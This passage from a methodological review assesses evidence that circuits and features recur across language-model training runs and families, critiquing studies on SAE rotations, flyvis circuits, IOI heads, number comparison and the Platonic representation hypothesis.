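Even if a universal neuron has a match in all four runs, as many as 53 per cent of runs could lack it. The evidence is slightly weaker than this figure suggests, because the researchers selected the neurons for matching well in those same four runs. They could avoid this selection effect without further training by choosing neurons that match well in three of the runs and counting how many have a match in the fourth.

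### Features that match only after a rotation

Two runs could also represent the same features along different axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tests this by training a sparse autoencoder on one run's activations and applying it to another's. McCann uses nine of the public Pythia-70m runs and a set of 104,000-parameter models that process nested brackets. The measure is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

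The autoencoder usually did worse than guessing the average when applied directly to the second run's activations. McCann then fitted a rotation to bring these activations as close as possible to the first run's on the same text, and applied the autoencoder again.

| Measure | Without the rotation | With the rotation | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, bracket models | Below 0 at every internal site | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.98 for random noise |
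| Explained variance, Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | – |
| Correlation of each feature's activity, bracket models | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.96 to 1.00 within one run |
| Correlation of each feature's activity, Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 | – |

McCann concludes that features are universal up to a rotation. The recovery in explained variance is large, but the autoencoder reconstructed the random noise in the table almost as well, and that noise matched the real activations only in mean and covariance. Explained variance therefore lacks assay sensitivity here. A better test is whether features are active on the same tokens. The rotation improves that match but leaves a large gap. In Pythia-70m, at most about half of the features at any site had a correlation above 0.5.

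Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. At intermediate layers, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different Pythia runs matched without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the runs differed by a random rotation, these directions should too, and the best match among 4,096 random candidates would average only about 0.16. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders began with the same random decoder and changed it little. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about autoencoders that share a seed.

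McCann also makes the stronger claim that the rotations are uniformly random. The evidence is that each is as far from the identity as a random rotation would be, and that a test comparing their eigenvalues with those of random rotations gave P ≈ 1.000. This treats a non-significant result as proof of sameness, and both checks can also miss rotations that aren't random. For example, a matrix that moves each of the 512 axes into the next one's place and the last into the first is not random, but it would pass both checks because it lies at exactly the expected distance, √(2 × 512) = 32, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. McCann separately ruled out simple reorderings of the axes, but the same matrix written in a different set of axes would pass that check too. The claim may still be roughly true, since random starting weights favour no particular direction.

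In the forum version, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann invites scrutiny of this claim and says the account would be refuted by a pair of very large models for which the rotation fails to improve reconstruction. The rotation would improve reconstruction for almost any pair, though, because it is fitted to make their activations alike. McCann also recommends rotating steering directions before moving them between runs, but lists the benefit as an untested prediction.

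The tests with McCann's strictest thresholds gave clearer answers. In three of four comparisons between bracket models, the outputs met a strict threshold for similarity. But the effects of ablating ten components in one model predicted the effects in the others with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the preset threshold of 0.99. This is good evidence that the models behave similarly but that their components contribute differently to that behaviour.

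All eight Pythia comparisons share one anchor run. If the rotation restored reconstruction in all eight, it would do so for at least 69 per cent of runs of this recipe. The data do not support the same claim about individual features.

### Fifty models of a fly's visual system

Matching components across models is the weak point of most of these studies. The flyvis models, which simulate the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion, avoid this problem. A map of the fly's connections fixes which of 64 cell types connect to which, and training adjusts only 734 parameters, such as the strength of each type of connection. Every component has the same biological name in all 50 trained models, so researchers can compare circuits directly.

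Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, searched each model for a small set of cell types that preserves the model's motion detection. The search began with a core of 21 types and added up to 15 others, one at a time. It succeeded if at least six of the eight kinds of motion-detecting cell kept the preferred direction they had in the full model and at least half of their selectivity for it.

The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 37 to 63 per cent for the success rate. The successful sets needed 3 to 15 added types. Mi1 was in all 25 sets and TmY15 was in 23, but the other types varied. In a separate experiment, silencing the motion-detecting cells' output almost abolished the tested behaviour in 40 models and left it largely intact in two.

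Some of this variation may come from the search, because a greedy search can miss a circuit that exists, and Dhawan notes that numerical noise affected some of its choices. Repeating the search several times on each model would show how much the sets vary when the model stays the same. The criterion is also lenient. Dhawan checked whether the cells' responses in six successful sets were also of roughly normal size, and only two sets passed.

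The strongest claim of sameness these results support is that, among models of this kind in which the search succeeds, at most 11 per cent would have a set without Mi1. They support no such claim about the circuit as a whole. It is also uncertain whether the 50 models differ only in their seed, because the original train-test split cannot be recovered.

Dhawan tested whether the search succeeded more often in better-trained models and found no significant association between success and the models' recorded task error (P = 0.78). The paper correctly notes that this does not establish equal task quality. The estimated association is −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, and with 25 models in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.26.

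## Comparisons of published models from different families

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model, so most claims that a mechanism is universal are based on published models. A *family* is a set of models from one developer with a similar design and usually similar training data, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Researchers take one or a few checkpoints from each family, look for the same circuit or features in all of them, and generalise from the results.

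### What a handful of checkpoints can stand for

There is usually only one checkpoint per family and size, so a researcher cannot tell whether a difference between a Llama model and a Gemma model comes from their recipes or would also appear between two training runs of either recipe. More test items make the comparison of these two checkpoints more precise, but they do not separate these two explanations.

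The models compared are not a random sample from any population, because developers publish the models that worked and researchers choose the ones that fit on their hardware. A confidence interval for "language models in general" therefore has no clear meaning.

Published models also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the task. Nearly all are transformers trained largely on text from the web, and they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

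Correlation reduces the *effective sample size*, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.68, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, as this formula implies. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.78, are together equivalent to about 1.2. These are correlations between answers. The corresponding correlation for circuits is unknown, but counting three families as three independent replications assumes that it is zero.

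### Indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

The best-known circuit comparisons use indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. *Inhibition heads* use this information to steer *mover heads* away from "John", and the mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. The two follow-up studies below are now dated, and their models are small by current standards.

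Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found every type of component from this circuit in GPT-2 medium, but one type, the *negative* mover heads, behaved differently. These heads lower the score of any name they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 medium the one active negative head attends only to the repeated name, and it contributes more to the right answer than any other head. The 78 per cent overlap in heads that the paper reports is between two tasks within GPT-2 medium, not between two models.

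Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same algorithm in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads thought to perform it by the effect of ablating everything that could influence it. The resulting share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. These shares stayed stable through training even when individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160m, for example, a head that had become a mover after 4 billion tokens of training stopped acting as one at 30 billion.

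Tigges and colleagues also found that Pythia's counterparts of the negative mover heads help performance by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas those in GPT-2 small hurt it by lowering the right name's score. GPT-2 medium behaves like Pythia in this respect, so the difference also exists between two sizes of GPT-2. A researcher who compared only GPT-2 small with Pythia would have attributed it to the model family.

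The step scores are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they seem. A score of 50 per cent means that other components account for half the effect. Tigges and colleagues included a head only if it already behaved to some degree as the algorithm requires. They also did not score a model known to use a different algorithm, so it is unclear how high such a model would score. They caution that their results may be specific to Pythia, whose models share an architecture and training set-up. Sun and Toneva's later test, which compares activations instead of steps, classified most pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models as different.

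### Comparing numbers in six models

More recently, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) examined how models from three families determine which of two numbers is larger. Their paper, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, was presented at a student workshop of the 2026 ACL conference. They used four Qwen models, one Llama and one Gemma, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each attention head by activation patching, using the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. They also plotted each layer's activations along the two directions of greatest variation to see where the two possible answers separated.

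In the Qwen models, patching pointed to a few heads, and the answers separated only after the layer containing the leading head. In Llama, the answers had separated by layer 13, before the leading head in layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, before the leading head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components.

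The table gives the published head scores for four-digit numbers. The last column shows the leading head's score divided by the sum of the ten highest scores.

| Model | Layer of leading head | Its score | Next highest score | Its share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.32 |
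| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 25 of 42 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.16 |

These scores do not support the conclusion about Llama, because its leading head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. Gemma fits the description better. Bhardia and colleagues judged both Llama and Gemma too diffuse for tracing connections between heads, so they traced them only in Qwen, which leaves no connections to compare across families. Even within Qwen, the strongest connection varied from 0.019 in one model to 0.404 in another, so "consistent" can only refer to the general layout.

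The early separation in Llama and Gemma is better evidence of a difference. But a plot of the two most variable directions might not show a weaker signal in the early layers of Qwen. Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the study, so size may explain part of the contrast. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma might have a circuit their tools could not find, yet say their result against universality still holds. I think the result is inconclusive, because failing to find a circuit does not show that there isn't one.

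### The same data as an equivalence claim

Suppose a researcher wants to use these scores to claim that Llama concentrates the task in one head as much as Qwen does. She could measure concentration as the leading head's share of the top ten scores on four-digit numbers. Her estimand could then be this Llama checkpoint's share minus the average share for Qwen models in this size range. Llama's share is 0.34 and the Qwen average is 0.29, so the estimate is 0.05.

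The floor for a single model's share is 0.10, its value if all ten heads mattered equally. Qwen2.5-3B can provide the ceiling, because Bhardia and colleagues tested it on numbers of three different lengths. The same two heads ranked highest each time, but the leading head's share was 0.41 for two-digit numbers, 0.43 for four-digit numbers and 0.36 for eight-digit numbers. Two models with the same mechanism could therefore easily differ by 0.07 if they were tested on different items.

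Nobody set a margin in advance. The rule used earlier in this report, a quarter of the lower confidence limit for the gap between the Qwen average and the floor, gives about 0.02. That is unrealistic for such a crude measure because it is much smaller than the variation within Qwen2.5-3B. Without a usable margin, she can report the smallest one that TOST would support. If the four Qwen models were independent, the 90 per cent interval for the difference would run from −0.07 to 0.17, so the smallest margin would be 0.17, nearly the whole distance from the Qwen average to the floor.

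The four Qwen models are probably not independent. If their correlation were 0.5 (an invented figure), the effective sample size would be 1.6 instead of 4. Correlation also makes the observed spread among the models too small. Correcting for both effects at this correlation would make the interval more than twice as wide. Only one Llama model was tested, so the claim cannot extend to other Llama models.

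The data would support this sentence: "On four-digit comparisons, the leading head's share was 0.34 in one Llama checkpoint and ranged from 0.21 to 0.43 in four Qwen checkpoints, which shows neither a difference between the families nor equivalence within any useful margin."

### Features in different language models

Comparing features across families is harder because researchers must first decide which features correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each autoencoder feature in one model with the feature in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then measured how similarly the paired features were arranged, using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA finds the linear combinations of the two sets of features that correlate best and averages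 those correlations. RSA correlates the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

For one pair of middle layers in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The arrangements of features are clearly related, but the low RSA shows that they are far from identical. SVCCA gives high scores even to arrangements whose distances differ greatly, because it can stretch and combine directions freely.

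These scores describe only a selected part of each model. Lan and colleagues dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most strongly activating words did not overlap, and features that matched more than one partner. This usually left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. The scores therefore measure how similar features are when they have a good match, and provide little evidence of how many features have one. Random pairing is also too low a baseline for pairs chosen by their correlation. A better baseline would apply the same selection to a model known to have different features.

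The study is often relevant to claims about different families, but its main comparisons are all between models of the same family (Pythia, Gemma or Llama). Its pairing method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which models from different families seldom do. Unmatched features are also hard to interpret, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds can have mostly different features.

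### The Platonic hypothesis and its recalibration

The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the much broader claim that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues supported it mainly with *neighbour overlap*. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten images nearest to it in a vision model's representations and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's. They then calculated what share of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap grew with the models' capability.

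In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five (204 pairs). They identified two reasons why larger models score higher even if their representations are unrelated. The first is that greater width inflates measures such as CKA. By the formula given earlier, two unrelated layers of random activations would score about 0.16 at the study's smallest ratio of width to number of images, and 0.89 at its largest. The second is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high one.

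To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, find the highest score over all layer pairs again, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance hardly affects this measure, because the expected overlap with shuffled captions is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

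The evidence that the CKA trend has disappeared is weaker than the evidence that the neighbour trend remains. If the CKA correlation of 0.45 comes from 12 independent language models, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.81, so a strong trend is still possible. The models come from only three families, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Two replies dispute which kinds of similarity increase with capability. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison mixed up two distinctions: local versus global structure, and which inputs are related versus how far apart they are. Its global measure counts the links shared by two models' *minimum spanning trees*, where each tree is the network of shortest total length that connects all the inputs in a model. This measure also rose with capability. When the shared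 links also had to agree closely in length, only about 6 per cent of the similarity remained, and the trend flattened.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 per cent of the shared tree links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is mostly another measure of local structure. They also argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For the first Llama models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

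Their results also show that such trends can reverse when the preprocessing changes. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the correlations of size with CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with the original preprocessing, but −1.00 and −0.92 with another standard method. Two of the families had only three sizes each. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so no result within such a family can have a P value below 1/6.

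The best-supported finding is that neighbour overlap exceeds chance. All 204 pairs remain significant after calibration, and the overlap rises with capability under the original protocol. But the overlap is low. In the experiments of Shi, Han and colleagues, the median overlap for pairs of vision and language models was 0.091 with 256 images and 0.0085 with 16,384. These medians are 2.3 and 14 times the chance level, but more than nine-tenths of the neighbours differ in both cases. Although these representations are becoming more similar, they would still fail an equivalence test at almost any margin.

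*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its proponents specify what they are comparing and which differences to ignore. Almost any two models can match on a small set of inputs if any linear map is allowed, but almost no two can if distances must agree exactly.

Similarity scores can also have a high floor when all the models compared are language models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Without the untrained baseline, 0.612 would look like strong evidence of convergence. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to shared architecture. They resampled pairs of models, so their confidence intervals are probably too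 narrow.

### Is a recurring motif good evidence?

There is a good argument that finding the same small circuit in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model is stronger evidence of universality than finding it in fifty reruns of one recipe. If the circuit were an accident of Llama's recipe, all fifty reruns of that recipe could have it, but it would be unlikely to appear in Qwen and Gemma. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) applies this reasoning to outputs. Four families of language model made similar errors about the world's writing systems, and the study treats this agreement as its strongest evidence that the errors do not come from any one model's design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and modalities "already overwhelming".

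The objection is that the recipes do not differ enough. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* attributes the shared errors to the fact that all four families draw their training text from the same web. This common source could equally explain a shared circuit, and so could the transformer architecture, as the untrained models of Usama and Chang suggest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even genuine convergence on similar internal structures would not show that models have recovered the structure of reality.

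Whether shared training data is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is that transformers trained on web text develop this circuit, shared data is part of what defines the population, and agreement between families is useful evidence. If the claim is that *any* system that learns the task will develop the circuit, shared data is a rival explanation for the agreement, and adding a fourth or fifth web-trained transformer would not rule it out. A model trained on very different text, or one with a different architecture, would be a much better test.

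Comparing three families also cannot replace reruns, because even if all three models have the circuit, up to 63 per cent of such models could lack it. Reruns show how reliably one training recipe produces the circuit, while comparisons between families show whether the circuit depends on the recipe. Training a few seeds with each of several recipes would provide some evidence on both.

Selective reporting is a separate problem. As an invented example, suppose a researcher examines 20 motifs in one model, and each has a 30 per cent chance of appearing to recur in any other model because the criteria are loose or the components are common. If the results are independent, a given motif has a 2.7 per cent chance of appearing to recur in all three other models she checks, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 42 per cent. A paper that describes only that motif would look convincing.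 Researchers also tend to study tasks for which someone has already found a clear circuit. Tigges and colleagues, for example, chose theirs partly because small models could learn them and earlier work had suggested how. This is sensible for a first study, but it favours circuits that are easy to find again. A researcher can largely avoid the problem by naming the motif and the models before looking, and by reporting every model in which she did not find it.
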